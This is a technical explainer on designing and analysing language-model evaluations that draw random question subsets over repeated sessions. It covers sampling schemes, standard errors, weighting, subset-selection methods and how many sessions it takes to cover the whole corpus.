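# Testing Language Models on Random Question Subsets over Repeated Sessions: Sampling Design, Session Counts and Independence

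## The design and what its score can describe

Some evaluators test a language model over many separate sessions, asking it a random selection of questions from a fixed collection in each one, and pool the answers from all the sessions into one score. The fixed collection is the *corpus*, which contains N questions. The questions drawn for one session are a *subset* of size m. A question can appear only once in a subset, but it can return in a later one. In each of the S *sessions*, the model answers one subset in a separate context, so it sees nothing from earlier sessions.

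Suppose a test runs S = 50 sessions, each with a random subset of m = 50 questions from a corpus of N = 500. The model gives 2,500 answers. Each question has a 0.1 chance of entering any given subset (its *inclusion probability*) and gets five answers on average over the whole run, though by chance some questions may get eight and others two. If 2,000 of the answers are correct, the score is 80%. Reporting this as "80% on 2,500 questions" would overstate the number of questions, because the corpus has only 500. How much the answers reveal about those 500 questions must be assessed separately from how much they reveal about any others.

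### Why evaluators draw subsets

Researchers most often test a model on only part of a question collection to reduce cost. *InstructReplay* (2026), which presents a method for teaching a model new facts without spoiling its general behaviour, is a typical case. To limit the expense of testing many models and training stages, the researchers used 285 questions from MMLU (a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects), 100 from a mathematics set and 64 of the 164 problems in a programming set. They selected the questions with the lowest hashes, which are scrambled numbers computed from each question's identifier. This works like a single random draw, with every model and training stage tested on the same questions.

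Redrawing the subset for every session saves less money than it seems to. In the running example, one session costs a tenth of a full pass through the corpus, so fifty sessions cost as much as five full passes. The lower cost per session is a good reason to use subsets when an evaluator runs one session a night and wants a result each morning, but an evaluator who runs all fifty in one afternoon could ask the model every question exactly five times for the same money.

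A second reason is context length, which matters only when the questions in a session share one conversation. If a question and its answer take up 200 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), 50 such pairs fill 10,000 tokens and 500 fill 100,000. A long conversation takes more compute to process, and some models cannot accept one of that length. If the evaluator sends each question in a fresh prompt, context length does not limit the size of the corpus.

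Test makers in education give different students different items partly so that students cannot train on a small set of items known to be on the test, as *Power analysis for a linear regression model when regressors are matrix sampled* (Kolenikov and Hammer, 2017) explains. Language models raise a similar worry, because questions that enter a model's training text inflate its later scores. Random subsets are weak protection against this. After 50 sessions on a company's servers, the evaluator has sent that company 2,500 questions, counting repeats, from a corpus of 500, which will have exposed nearly all of it. Withholding the questions from developers protects them better. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an evaluation programme whose datasets developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark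 Performance*.

The last reason is to claim breadth. Fifty questions cover little of a field as wide as medicine or law. Fifty sessions with fresh questions look like a broad test, even though each session covers only a small part of the field. Researchers testing schoolchildren worked out the logic and limits of this trade-off.

### Matrix sampling in education

Lord (1961), in *Estimating Norms by Item Sampling*, compared two ways of estimating how a population of 1,000 people would score on a 70-item test. One gave the whole test to 100 of them, and the other gave all 1,000 a sample of seven items each, so both collected 7,000 answers. On real data, the seven-item samples usually gave a slightly better estimate of the score distribution than the full test did. Later writers usually cite the article Lord published under the same title in *Educational and Psychological Measurement* (Lord,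 1962). By the time of Shoemaker's 1973 work, the method was called *multiple matrix sampling*. The matrix is a table with a row for each person and a column for each item, and each person fills only some of the cells in their row.

Gonzalez and Rutkowski, in *Principles of multiple matrix booklet designs and parameter recovery in large-scale assessments*, trace the method from these beginnings to large public surveys of schooling. The American National Assessment of Educational Progress adopted a version in 1983/84. The international mathematics survey TIMSS had 215 mathematics items in 2007, far too many for one sitting, so its designers sorted them into 14 blocks and gave each student two. This produced no usable scores for individual students, but the surveys were designed to estimate averages for whole populations across a wide syllabus, using about ninety minutes of each child's time.

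TIMSS assigned its blocks by a fixed plan. The design with language models is closer to *random item sampling*, in which each test taker gets a separate random draw from the pool. Jewsbury (2026), in *Group-Level Inference with Micro-Assessments*, finds that group averages stay nearly unbiased even when each person answers a single item. In his account, the design as a whole must cover the content, rather than each test form, but validity still depends on the quality and representativeness of the entire pool.

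The arithmetic of drawing items carries over to language models, but the main argument for drawing them does not, at least not directly. Lord's seven-item samples had the advantage of reaching 1,000 people where the full test reached 100, and people differ. Jewsbury shows that no amount of testing can make a group average more certain than the number of test takers allows. An evaluation of one model has only one test taker. Its fifty sessions are fifty sittings by the same candidate, and questions are what is in short supply. The result from the school surveys is about sampling people, so it does not directly justify using the design to test a single model.

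### LADDER, a study of the same size

*LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn from experience which subjects they are good at. In each session, a model answers a series of questions, and a simulated user reacts to each answer, not always correctly. The model then estimates its own accuracy in each subject, and Yin and colleagues compare that estimate with its recorded accuracy. The evaluation has the same dimensions as the running example. Its corpus holds 500 MMLU questions, 25 from each of 20 subjects, and each of 18 models went through 50 sessions of 50 attempted turns.

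The number of answers that counted per model was often well below 2,500, ranging from 914 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the full 2,500 for GPT-5.5. Across all 18 models, 35,898 of the 45,000 attempted turns counted, or about 80%. Yin and colleagues score only responses from which they can read one of the letters A to D. For Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, they also exclude 232 turns per model on mathematical word problems, which lie outside the 20 subjects.

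These gaps change what a score describes. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy of 93.0% is the share of correct answers among its 914 readable ones, out of 2,500 planned. If the other 1,586 turns all counted as wrong, its accuracy would be 34%. That lower figure is not a fair measure of the model's ability, but the difference shows how much the score depends on assuming that the unreadable turns resembled the readable ones. A report of such an evaluation should therefore give the number of answers it scored.

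In the appendix that covers LADDER's session protocol and the partitioning of its question pool, Yin and colleagues describe the subjects, the turns and the simulated users. They do not state how they assigned questions to sessions, or whether a question could come up twice in one session. Two session excerpts with the same simulated user, each from a different model, open with different questions, which is consistent with a random draw but also with many other rules. LADDER is therefore a real example of the design's size and shape, but it is unclear whether it drew its questions at random.

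LADDER's sessions also differ from those of the running example because each answering prompt contains only the current question and none of the earlier turns. A session in LADDER groups the history used for the self-assessment and has much less to do with how the model answers.

| | Running example | LADDER |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus (N) | 500 questions | 500 MMLU questions, 25 in each of 20 subjects |
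| Questions per session (m) | 50 | 50 attempted turns |
| Sessions (S) | 50 | 50 per model |
| Scored answers | 2,500 | 914 to 2,500 per model |
| Choice of questions for a session | random, no repeats inside a session | not stated |
| What the model sees when answering | the context of its session | the current question only |

### From answers to an interval

Suppose the model gets 40 of 50 questions right in one session. If each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores 0, the *mean* is the sum of the scores divided by the number of questions, 40/50 = 0.80.

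The *variance* measures how far individual scores lie from the mean. It is the sum of the squared differences between each score and the mean, divided by one less than the number of scores. The forty right answers each lie 0.2 above the mean and contribute 40 × 0.04 = 1.6 to the sum. The ten wrong answers each lie 0.8 below it and contribute 10 × 0.64 = 6.4. The sum is 8.0, so the variance is 8.0/49 = 0.163.

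The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates, over imagined repetitions of the whole design. For independent scores it is the square root of the variance divided by the number of scores:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{0.163/50} = 0.057$$

A *95% confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the mean to 1.96 above it, here from 0.69 to 0.91. If the assumptions hold, about 95 of every 100 intervals built this way contain the true value. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends these formulas for ordinary question-and-answer tests. One session gives only a rough estimate, since a model with a true rate of 70% and one with a true rate of 90% could both plausibly get 40 out of 50.

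If the same formula is applied to all 2,500 answers, 2,000 of them correct, the standard error falls to 0.008. The interval then runs from 78.4% to 81.6%, which looks seven times as precise. Miller warns against this when the aim is to learn about questions beyond the test, because several answers to one question are not independent draws. If a model never changes its answer to a given question, its fifth answer to question 212 repeats its first, and the evaluator learns nothing new about how the model handles questions in general.

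Real models lie between total consistency and coin-tossing, so it helps to split the variance by source. *Question variance* is how much the model's expected score differs between questions. *Answer variance* is how much its score on the same question varies between repeated answers. There can also be *session variance*, from shifts that move all the answers in a session together, such as a change to the model between sessions.

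The same average can hide very different mixtures of these. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's announcement of a statistical guide to AI evaluation, gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A set of models averaged about 83% both on "Penguins in a Table", word problems about small tables of data, and on "Formal Fallacies", in which the model judges whether an argument is valid. The models were more consistent on each single table problem than on each single fallacy problem, but their results varied more from one table problem to the next. More repetitions would therefore help more with the fallacies, while more questions would help more with the tables.

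A chatbot's average score can also stay much the same between sessions in ordinary use, even as its individual answers change. In *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids* (2025), researchers noticed this when testing chatbots on Japan's licensing examination for dietitians, so they picked three questions at random from each subject field and asked each one ten times, in independent sessions. One chatbot, Bing-Precise, had high overall accuracy but limited consistency in giving the correct answer, which its average alone would not have shown.

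### Corpus average or population average

The standard error describes how far an estimate tends to fall from its target, so an evaluator has to name the target before calculating it. In this design, the target can be the *corpus average*, which is the model's expected score over the N questions in the corpus, or the *population average*, which is its expected score over the wider body of questions that the corpus is meant to represent. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues make the same distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), where they call the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

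Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and compared several ways of calculating the intervals, including mixed models, which estimate question difficulty and model ability together. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the estimates came out similar whichever target the evaluator had in mind. The intervals did not. Those for generalized accuracy were wider, because they allow for the fact that a different set of questions might have ended up in the benchmark. NIST draws out a consequence that anyone reading a leaderboard should know: some pairs of models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. (A difference is *significant* when it is larger than chance would readily produce, which for a 95% interval means that the interval excludes zero.)

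Suppose two models that never change their answers take all 500 questions of the running example. Model A gets 400 right and Model B gets 385, so their corpus averages are 80% and 77%. The three-point gap has no sampling error, and anyone who repeats the test will find it again. If the 500 questions are instead treated as a sample from a larger body, the two scores have standard errors of 1.8 and 1.9 percentage points. The difference between them has a standard error of 2.6 points (the square root of the sum of their squares) and a 95% interval from −2.1 to +8.1 points. A is therefore certainly better on this corpus, but B might be better on other questions of the same kind. Matching the two models question by question usually narrows such an interval, sometimes enough to exclude zero, but the difference on this corpus and the difference on the larger body remain separate quantities.

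In the running example, the standard error of 0.008 is about right for the corpus average if the draws are random and the answers independent. It can be far too small for the population average, because the 2,500 answers come from at most 500 questions.

The corpus average is useful to a developer who compares successive versions of a model on a fixed set of questions, as in *InstructReplay*, and to a hospital that has written down the 500 questions it expects its staff to ask. But most statements about test results name a subject or a skill. "The model is 80% accurate in chemistry" is a claim about chemistry questions in general, so it requires the population average. NIST leaves the choice of target to evaluators and asks them to state it.

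The population average has its own weakness, which is that someone has to define the population. Miller openly assumes that the questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population". The assumption is useful, but few corpora were built that way. Yin and colleagues divide their 500 questions equally among 20 subjects, 13 of them in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. If these questions are a sample of anything, it is a population with about two-thirds of its questions in those fields, and it is hard to think of a user whose questions look like that. This is not a fault in LADDER, which uses accuracy as a yardstick for self-assessment, but it would become one if someone quoted the accuracies as measures of general knowledge.

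A score such as the 80% in the running example can thus support three claims. The *coverage* claim is that the sessions together tested the model on all or nearly all of the corpus. The *precision* claim is that 80% is close to the corpus average. The *generalisation* claim is that the result holds for questions outside the corpus.

Coverage, a precise corpus average and generalisation to new questions are separate, and each can fail while another holds. People confuse them, usually by treating coverage as generalisation, because all three seem to grow with the number of answers. A single pass through the corpus covers every question, but the corpus average can still be uncertain if the model's answers vary between attempts. The average can also be known closely when a few of the 500 questions never came up, because so few can hardly change it. An evaluator who ran 5,000 sessions instead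 of 50 would have 250,000 answers, near-certain coverage and a very precise corpus average, but would still have only 500 questions from which to judge how the model would do on a new one.

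## Drawing the subsets

An evaluator can use a session's score to estimate performance on the whole corpus only if they know each question's chance of being drawn. The simplest procedure gives every question the same chance. More elaborate procedures balance how often each question appears across sessions, fix the mix of topics, or control which questions appear together, but they require more record-keeping.

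### A fresh random draw

For a *simple random draw*, the evaluator shuffles the 500 question identifiers by computer and takes the first 50. Each new session starts again from the full list. Every possible set of 50 is equally likely, so every question has the same inclusion probability, m/N = 0.1.

Equal chances make the session score an *unbiased* estimate of the corpus average, meaning that over many draws it leans neither high nor low. Write $p_i$ for the model's expected score on question i. If question i is in the subset, it adds $p_i/m$ to the expected session score, and it is in the subset with probability m/N. Summing over the corpus gives

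$$E[\text{session score}] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{m}{N}\cdot\frac{p_i}{m} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

which is the corpus average. The m cancels, so this holds for subsets of any size, and the average of fifty such scores is unbiased too. The argument assumes that the model's expected score on a question does not depend on the other questions in the session.

Suppose a corpus has four questions, A to D, and a model always fails A and always gets the others right. Its corpus average is 75%. Of the six possible subsets of two questions, the three that contain A score 50% and the other three score 100%. These scores average 75%, though no single subset scores 75%. An unbiased procedure can still give a score far from the corpus average on any one draw. In the running example, if the model always gets the same 400 questions right, one session's score typically differs from 80% by 5.4 percentage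 points.

### Rotation

Fresh draws leave some questions with more answers than others, and *rotation* evens out the number of answers. The evaluator shuffles the corpus, splits it into ten blocks of 50 and uses one block in each of the next ten sessions, then reshuffles and starts a new cycle. Each cycle covers the whole corpus, which takes far longer with fresh draws, and after five cycles every question has exactly five answers. A question still has a 0.1 chance of appearing in any given session, so the session scores remain unbiased.

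A complete cycle also removes the error in the corpus average that comes from which questions are drawn. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, ten sessions give that average exactly.

The drawback is that sessions within a cycle depend on each other. If the first nine blocks are easy, the tenth has to be hard. An evaluator who treats the ten scores as independent and calculates the standard error from their spread will overstate the uncertainty. If a run stops mid-cycle, some questions will have one fewer answer than the rest. Reshuffling between cycles is worthwhile because otherwise the same 50 questions always appear together, and the evaluator cannot separate the effect of a question from the effect of the others in its block.

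### Quotas by topic

In a *stratified draw*, the evaluator sorts the corpus by topic and draws a set number of questions from each. Suppose the corpus has 400 general questions, of which the model always gets 360 right, and 100 law questions, of which it always gets 40 right. A simple random draw of 50 contains ten law questions on average, but anything from five to fifteen is normal, and each extra law question lowers the expected session score by one percentage point. Quotas of 40 general and 10 law questions remove this variation while still giving every question a 0.1 chance of being drawn. The typical error of one session's score falls from 5.4 points to 4.7. The gain is modest, even though the model's accuracy differs by 50 points between the two topics, because most of the variation is between questions on the same topic.

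Tests on real benchmarks (public question sets for comparing models) also find little difference between sampling methods. Das, Patwari and colleagues (*MINCE*, 2026) drew 100 subsets by each of three methods: simple random draws, stratified draws, and draws from clusters of similarly worded questions. With 1,500 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, the average error was 0.85 points for all three methods. With 250 of the 541 questions in IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, it ranged from 1.37 to 1.52 points. They conclude that the number of questions matters more than which ones are chosen, at least once the number is large enough.

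A better reason for quotas is to guarantee enough answers to score each topic separately. A session does not always divide evenly among topics. With a corpus like LADDER's, which has 25 questions in each of 20 subjects, an equal quota for a session of 50 would be two and a half questions per subject. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses a common version of the equal quota that rounds down, which here would give two questions per subject and a session of only 40. To keep 50, the evaluator can pick ten subjects at random for each session, then draw three questions from each of those and two from each of the rest. Every question's chance of being drawn is then 0.1 again.

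Quota draws are also a reasonable baseline for more sophisticated designs. In *EvalResearchBench*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build short evaluations that reproduce models' results on 14 established benchmarks. For comparison, they drew 120 questions at random from 16 public sources, with a fixed quota for each source. Of the eight agent-built evaluations with complete results, seven matched the benchmark scores more closely than the random draw did, but only four were better at predicting which of two models ranked higher on the benchmarks.

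### Balanced blocks

In a *balanced incomplete block design*, each session contains only part of the corpus, and every pair of questions appears together equally often. Kolenikov and Hammer give an example from a survey of five personality traits. If each form covers two traits, ten forms cover every pair once, and each trait appears on four forms.

Balanced pairs of questions are useful when an evaluator wants to know whether success on one question goes with success on another in the same session, or whether one question changes how the model answers the next. They are not needed to estimate the corpus average. For example, if each of three survey forms asks about only one of three traits, the survey can still be used to estimate the average of every trait, but not how the traits are related, because nobody answered questions on two of them.

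Exact balance is impractical for the running example because it would take at least 4,990 sessions. Suppose each question appears in r sessions and each pair in λ sessions. Each question appears with 49 others per session and must appear with each of the 499 others λ times, so 49r = 499λ. Since 499 is prime, r must be at least 499, which requires at least 499 × 500 / 50 = 4,990 sessions. A workable compromise is to sort the questions into 20 groups of 25 and put two groups in each session, so that every pair of groups appears together once in 190 sessions. With fifty simple random draws, about 61% of question pairs never appear together, but this does not harm the average.

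### Correcting for unequal chances

If the evaluator wants as many answers on law as on everything else, each session now draws 25 questions of each kind from the corpus of 400 general and 100 law questions. A general question has a 25/400 = 1/16 chance of appearing, and a law question has a 25/100 = 1/4 chance. The model gets 22.5 general and 10 law questions right on average, so its expected session score is 32.5/50 = 65%, although its corpus average is 80%. Running more sessions would make the 65% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 80%.

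The remedy is to divide each score by the question's inclusion probability before adding up. With $y_i$ for the score on question i and $\pi_i$ for its inclusion probability, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{subset}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Each general question counts for 16 questions in the corpus, and each law question counts for 4. If the model gets 23 general and 10 law questions right in one session, the weighted estimate is (23 × 16 + 10 × 4)/500 = 81.6%, while the plain average is 66%. Over many sessions, the weighted estimates average 80%.

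Weights can only adjust for questions that had some chance of appearing. If the evaluator filters out every question above a certain length, those questions have an inclusion probability of zero, and the result describes only the remaining questions.

Unequal selection chances need no correction when they match the intended average. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) wanted 40 audio tasks to count equally, although some had many more questions than others. They gave each question a selection chance of 1/(T·x), where T is the number of tasks and x is the number of questions in its task, so every task supplied the same number of questions on average. The plain mean then estimates the average over tasks. In the law example, the average over the two topics is (90 + 40)/2 = 65%, so the plain score is right for this purpose, although it was wrong for the corpus. Evaluators have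 to say which average they report.

### How a draw goes wrong

A computer's random numbers start from a *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If the program sets the same seed at the start of every session, all fifty sessions contain the same 50 questions. The run still produces 2,500 answers, but nine-tenths of the corpus never comes up, and the typical error from the draw stays at 5.4 points however many sessions are run. Das and colleagues fix a seed because they want to give every model the same subset. For repeated sessions, the evaluator should set the seed once for the whole run or derive a new one from each session's number. A program that restarts after a crash may replay its first draws, so the evaluator should check for this too.

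Another mistake is to throw away subsets that look awkward. In the four-question corpus, suppose A and B are both long, and the evaluator redraws whenever they come up together. Of the five remaining subsets, A and B each appear in two, while C and D each appear in three. The model fails only A, which now comes up too rarely, so its average score rises from 75% to 80%. The evaluator can work out the new chances and reweight if the redraws follow a fixed rule set before seeing any answers, but not if they were made because a score looked odd.

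Changing the corpus during the run makes it unclear which version the score describes. Suppose the evaluator deletes 50 faulty questions after 25 sessions, and the model had been failing all of them. The model's corpus average rises from 80% to 88.9%, but its pooled score over 50 sessions is about 84.4%, which matches neither version's average. The evaluator can fix this by also dropping the deleted questions from the first 25 sessions. New questions are harder to handle because they could not have appeared in the earlier sessions. The evaluator can reweight by each question's chance of appearing over the whole run or report the two versions separately.

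All these repairs depend on a record of which questions each session included. Without one, nobody can count the answers per question, apply weights, or notice that fifty sessions used the same subset. The record should hold the corpus version, the seed, and, for each answer, the session, the question's identifier and position, and the score. It takes up very little space, and nobody can reconstruct it later from the scores alone.

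### Choosing informative questions instead

A random draw includes some questions whose results an evaluator could have guessed. If forty earlier models all got question 17 right, a new one very probably will too. Many researchers have therefore used earlier models' results to try to pick the most informative questions. They usually want one small subset that can replace the whole benchmark, which every later model takes once.

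*tinyBenchmarks* (2024), an early and much-cited example, used 100 curated questions, less than 1% of MMLU, to estimate models' scores on the full test with an average error below 2%. It uses *item response theory*, a statistical approach from educational testing that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test taker's ability. The researchers fitted it to the results of about 300 earlier models, grouped questions that behaved alike, and kept one from each group.

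Estimating a full benchmark score from a subset involves two steps, choosing the questions and predicting the score from the answers. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) separated the two in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks and allowed each method 50 questions per new model. In their first test, the new models were a random quarter of the pool, so they resembled the earlier ones. Drawing 50 questions at random and fitting a *ridge regression* (a linear formula that predicts the full score from the 50 answers, with a penalty on large coefficients) cut the error by 37% compared with the plain average. Searching 10,000 random subsets for the best one increased the reduction only to 42%, and the strongest method from *tinyBenchmarks* cut the error by 30%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the prediction step.

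Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, choose questions whose results track the full score but overlap little with each other. They then predict the full score with a form of ridge regression that also takes pairs of questions into account. On benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring, this beat the other methods, including random subsets with ordinary ridge regression, when it had 30 or 50 earlier models to learn from, but it struggled with only 15.

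### Models unlike the earlier ones

A regression fitted to earlier models can predict a full score from fifty answers, but a new model may not follow the same pattern. To test this, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt fitted each method on weaker models and predicted the scores of the strongest. Most methods then did no better than a plain average over a random draw. On ImageNet, an image-recognition test, they fitted the regression to models below 80% accuracy. It still helped with new models in that range, but its predictions were much worse for more accurate models.

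Bowyer and colleagues see a related problem in their own method, which tends to overestimate the scores of the weakest models and underestimate those of the strongest. They advise against using their subsets on models much better or worse than those used to build them. This is a serious restriction, since people often test a new model because it may be better than the old ones.

One method did hold up on stronger models, and it depends on a random draw. *Augmented inverse propensity weighting* (AIPW) starts from the plain average over n random questions and corrects it for an easy or hard draw, using predictions from earlier models' results:

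$$\text{estimate} = \bar{y}_{\text{drawn}} + \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\left(\hat{y}_{\text{rest}} - \hat{y}_{\text{drawn}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{y}_{\text{drawn}}$ is the model's actual average on the drawn questions, and the two $\hat{y}$ terms are its average predicted scores on the undrawn and the drawn questions. Suppose a model scores 80% on 50 of the 500 questions. The predictions average 75% on those 50 and 70% on the other 450, which suggests that the subset is easy. The corrected estimate is 80 + 0.9 × (70 − 75) = 75.5%. If the predictions are 10 points too high everywhere, the error cancels in the subtraction. Useless predictions are about equally wrong on drawn and undrawn questions, so the correction does not systematically raise or lower the estimate.

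The gains are modest, though. Under Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's formula, predictions that correlate at 0.5 with the real scores would reduce the typical error in this example by at most about 12%. They also found that the advantage shrinks as new models differ more from old ones. *BayesAME* (2026) extends AIPW with Bayesian methods and matches or improves on the original.

### When there are few earlier models

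Zhang, Dorner and Hardt had results for at least 84 models on every benchmark and used three-quarters of the models for fitting. Evaluators of a new or private corpus will rarely have so many. Gan and colleagues used 12 audio models for fitting and tested ten selection methods on six others. With 50 questions, the plain average of a random draw correlated at 0.86 with the full score. Adding ridge regression lowered the correlation to 0.79, probably because the regression fitted quirks of the 12 models. The best method, which grouped questions by their sound, their meaning and earlier models' scores, reached 0.93. With 200 questions, the correlation was 0.96 for random draws and 0.98 for the best method.

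Choosing questions that seem informative can give worse estimates than drawing them at random. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, collected the answers of 18 frontier models to more than 61,000 prompts from 35 benchmarks. Random draws of 120 prompts had an average relative error of 9%. Choosing the prompts that best tracked the models' overall scores raised the error to 38%, and choosing the hardest prompts raised it to 68%. Both methods tended to take most of their prompts from a single benchmark, and an average over the hardest questions also understates how well models do on the rest.

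Their own method achieved 6%. It compares questions by the text of their prompts and reference answers, not by earlier model results, and picks a set that contains a close match for every prompt in the collection. It uses some model results to tune one setting, but its similarity measure does not change when new models appear. Similarities that Yao and colleagues derived from model results were much less stable. When they repeated the calculation with different groups of models, the correlation between the results ranged from 0.30 on one benchmark to 0.92 on another.

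### Adaptive testing

In *adaptive testing*, the computer chooses each question in light of the model's earlier answers. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried this on six safety benchmarks. They first used earlier models' results to estimate each question's difficulty and its *discrimination*, which is how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. The test then starts from a middling estimate of the new model's ability, asks the question that promises the most information, updates the estimate and repeats. The information from a question is

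$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

where a is its discrimination and P is the predicted chance that this model handles it safely. A question with P = 0.5 is worth nearly three times as much as an equally discriminating one with P = 0.9.

The table gives the correlation between ten new models' ranking on the questions asked and their ranking on the whole benchmark. A value of 1 means both rankings put the models in the same order.

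| Benchmark | Questions in full | Questions asked | Adaptive test | Random draw, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On AIR-Bench 2024, the adaptive test reached 0.91 with six questions, but its advantage had almost disappeared by 38 questions, when it reached 0.94 and random draws reached 0.93. On SafetyBench, random draws passed 0.90 with about 556 questions, while the adaptive test was still below 0.90 at 3,000. Only 19 models were available for estimating the properties of the SafetyBench questions. WMDP also had only 19, and adaptive testing did well there, so a shortage of models cannot fully explain the SafetyBench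 result.

These figures concern the order of the language models, not their corpus averages. An adaptive test gives better models harder questions, so the raw percentage doesn't estimate the corpus average. An evaluator would have to calculate the expected score on all 500 questions from the estimated ability, which relies on the statistical model being right about questions the language model wasn't asked.

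Even for ranking, a very small subset can only separate models whose full scores are far apart. Yauney and colleagues compared six ways of choosing between 10 and 1,000 questions, using results from several hundred models. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, no method ordered two models correctly more than 65% of the time if their full scores were two points apart. With 500 questions, random draws ordered such pairs correctly more than 90% of the time. Choosing questions deliberately helped most with the smallest subsets, and by about 250 questions random draws were competitive. For models more than four points apart, ten well-chosen questions were enough to rank them.

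Selecting questions can also help when the goal is to tell models apart by their habits rather than to estimate an average. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) uses one-word replies to prompts such as "Name a sound" to identify which of 94 models is answering. Ten selected questions, each asked twice, identified the right model 81% of the time, compared with 68% for ten random ones. But which questions look most informative depends partly on chance, since lists selected separately from two halves of the data shared only four of their first ten questions.

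### Unlucky draws

Random draws have a weakness of their own, which Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, examined on 70 benchmarks. Most random subsets give small errors, but a few give much larger ones. A subset that is too easy for one model is usually too easy for others as well, because models tend to fail the same questions, so one bad draw can shift all their scores in the same direction. For a large group of models, the typical size of this common shift is approximately

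$$s = \sigma\sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{\frac{N-m}{m(N-1)}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of scores between questions and ρ is the average correlation between models' results. With 50 questions from 500, σ = 0.4 and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the shift is typically 2.9 points, and about one draw in twenty shifts the group's average by more than 5.8. Testing more models on the same subset does not help.

Their remedy, BestRand, keeps the random draw but checks it first. For a subset of 50, it works like this:

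1. Draw a pool of 200 questions at random and run five "probe" models on them.
2. Calculate each probe model's average over the pool.
3. Draw 128 candidate subsets of 50 from the pool, and keep the one on which the probe models' averages come closest to their pool averages.
4. Test all the other models on that subset.

This is like redrawing awkward subsets, but with a rule that is fixed in advance and uses no answers from the models under test. It does not guarantee equal inclusion probabilities, so the case for it rests on measured errors. On 44 text benchmarks, with a tenth of the questions, the average error was 2.67 points for BestRand, 3.17 for a plain random draw, 3.26 for *tinyBenchmarks* and 6.78 for another method that clusters questions by earlier results.

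Ling and colleagues gave the methods that learn from earlier models only five such models, which put those methods at a disadvantage. With hundreds or thousands, the best of them did about as well as BestRand. The researchers also tested models that differed from the earlier ones in score, family or release date. Averaged over these three differences, the error was 1.69 points for BestRand, 1.95 for random draws and 2.36 for *tinyBenchmarks*. Every method that had learned from earlier results did worse than the plain random draw in each of these tests. Frozen subsets can also fail on particular models. One that Das and colleagues had chosen using seven models gave small errors on most others, but was off by 8.2 points on IFEval for a compressed version of Phi-4-mini.

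Nearly all this research concerns a single small subset that evaluators use repeatedly, so the error from an unlucky choice persists. Drawing a new subset for every session averages out this error. Over fifty independent draws, the typical shift of 2.9 points in the example shrinks by a factor of √50, to 0.4 points, without probe models or earlier results. Repetition doesn't reduce the error of a selected subset, because every session would use the same 50 questions. An adaptive test that starts afresh each time would also give the same model many of the same questions. Selection is worth considering when an evaluator can run only one short session per model. Over fifty sessions, rotation covers every question in the corpus, so evaluators don't have to guess which ones matter.

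## How many sessions it takes to cover the corpus

Rotation covers all 500 questions of the running example in ten sessions. Fresh random draws take much longer because each new subset repeats some questions from earlier sessions.

Each session leaves out a given question with probability 1 − m/N, which is 0.9 in the running example. The draws are independent, so all S sessions leave it out with probability 0.9 to the power S. Adding this up over the corpus gives the expected number of unasked questions:

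$$E[\text{unasked}] = N\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)^{S}$$

*Corpus coverage* is the share of the corpus that comes up at least once. Its expected value after S sessions is 1 − (1 − m/N)^S. The first session adds 50 new questions. On average, the second adds 45, the eleventh adds 17, and the fiftieth adds 0.3.

| Sessions | Expected unasked questions | Expected corpus coverage | Chance that no question is missing |
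|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 174 | 65.1% | practically zero |
| 20 | 61 | 87.8% | practically zero |
| 29 | 24 | 95.3% | practically zero |
| 50 | 2.6 | 99.5% | 7% |
| 65 | 0.5 | 99.9% | 59% |
| 88 | 0.05 | 99.99% | 95% |

The last column uses a result from Berend and Sher (2026), *Asymptotic Results for Uniform Group Drawing in the Coupon Collector's Problem*. When each subset is a fixed share of a large corpus, the number of unasked questions near the end of the process approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events. The chance that every question has been asked is then about e^(−m), where m is the expected number of unasked questions. For 50 sessions this gives 7.6%, and an exact calculation gives 7.3%. Nearly nine in ten runs of 50 sessions would miss between one and five questions.

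"95% coverage" can mean either that the sessions cover 95% of the questions on average or that they have a 95% chance of covering every question. If each session draws a random 10% of 500 questions, the first takes ln(0.05)/ln(0.9) = 28.4 sessions, so 29, and the second takes about ln(0.05/500)/ln(0.9) = 87.4, so 88.

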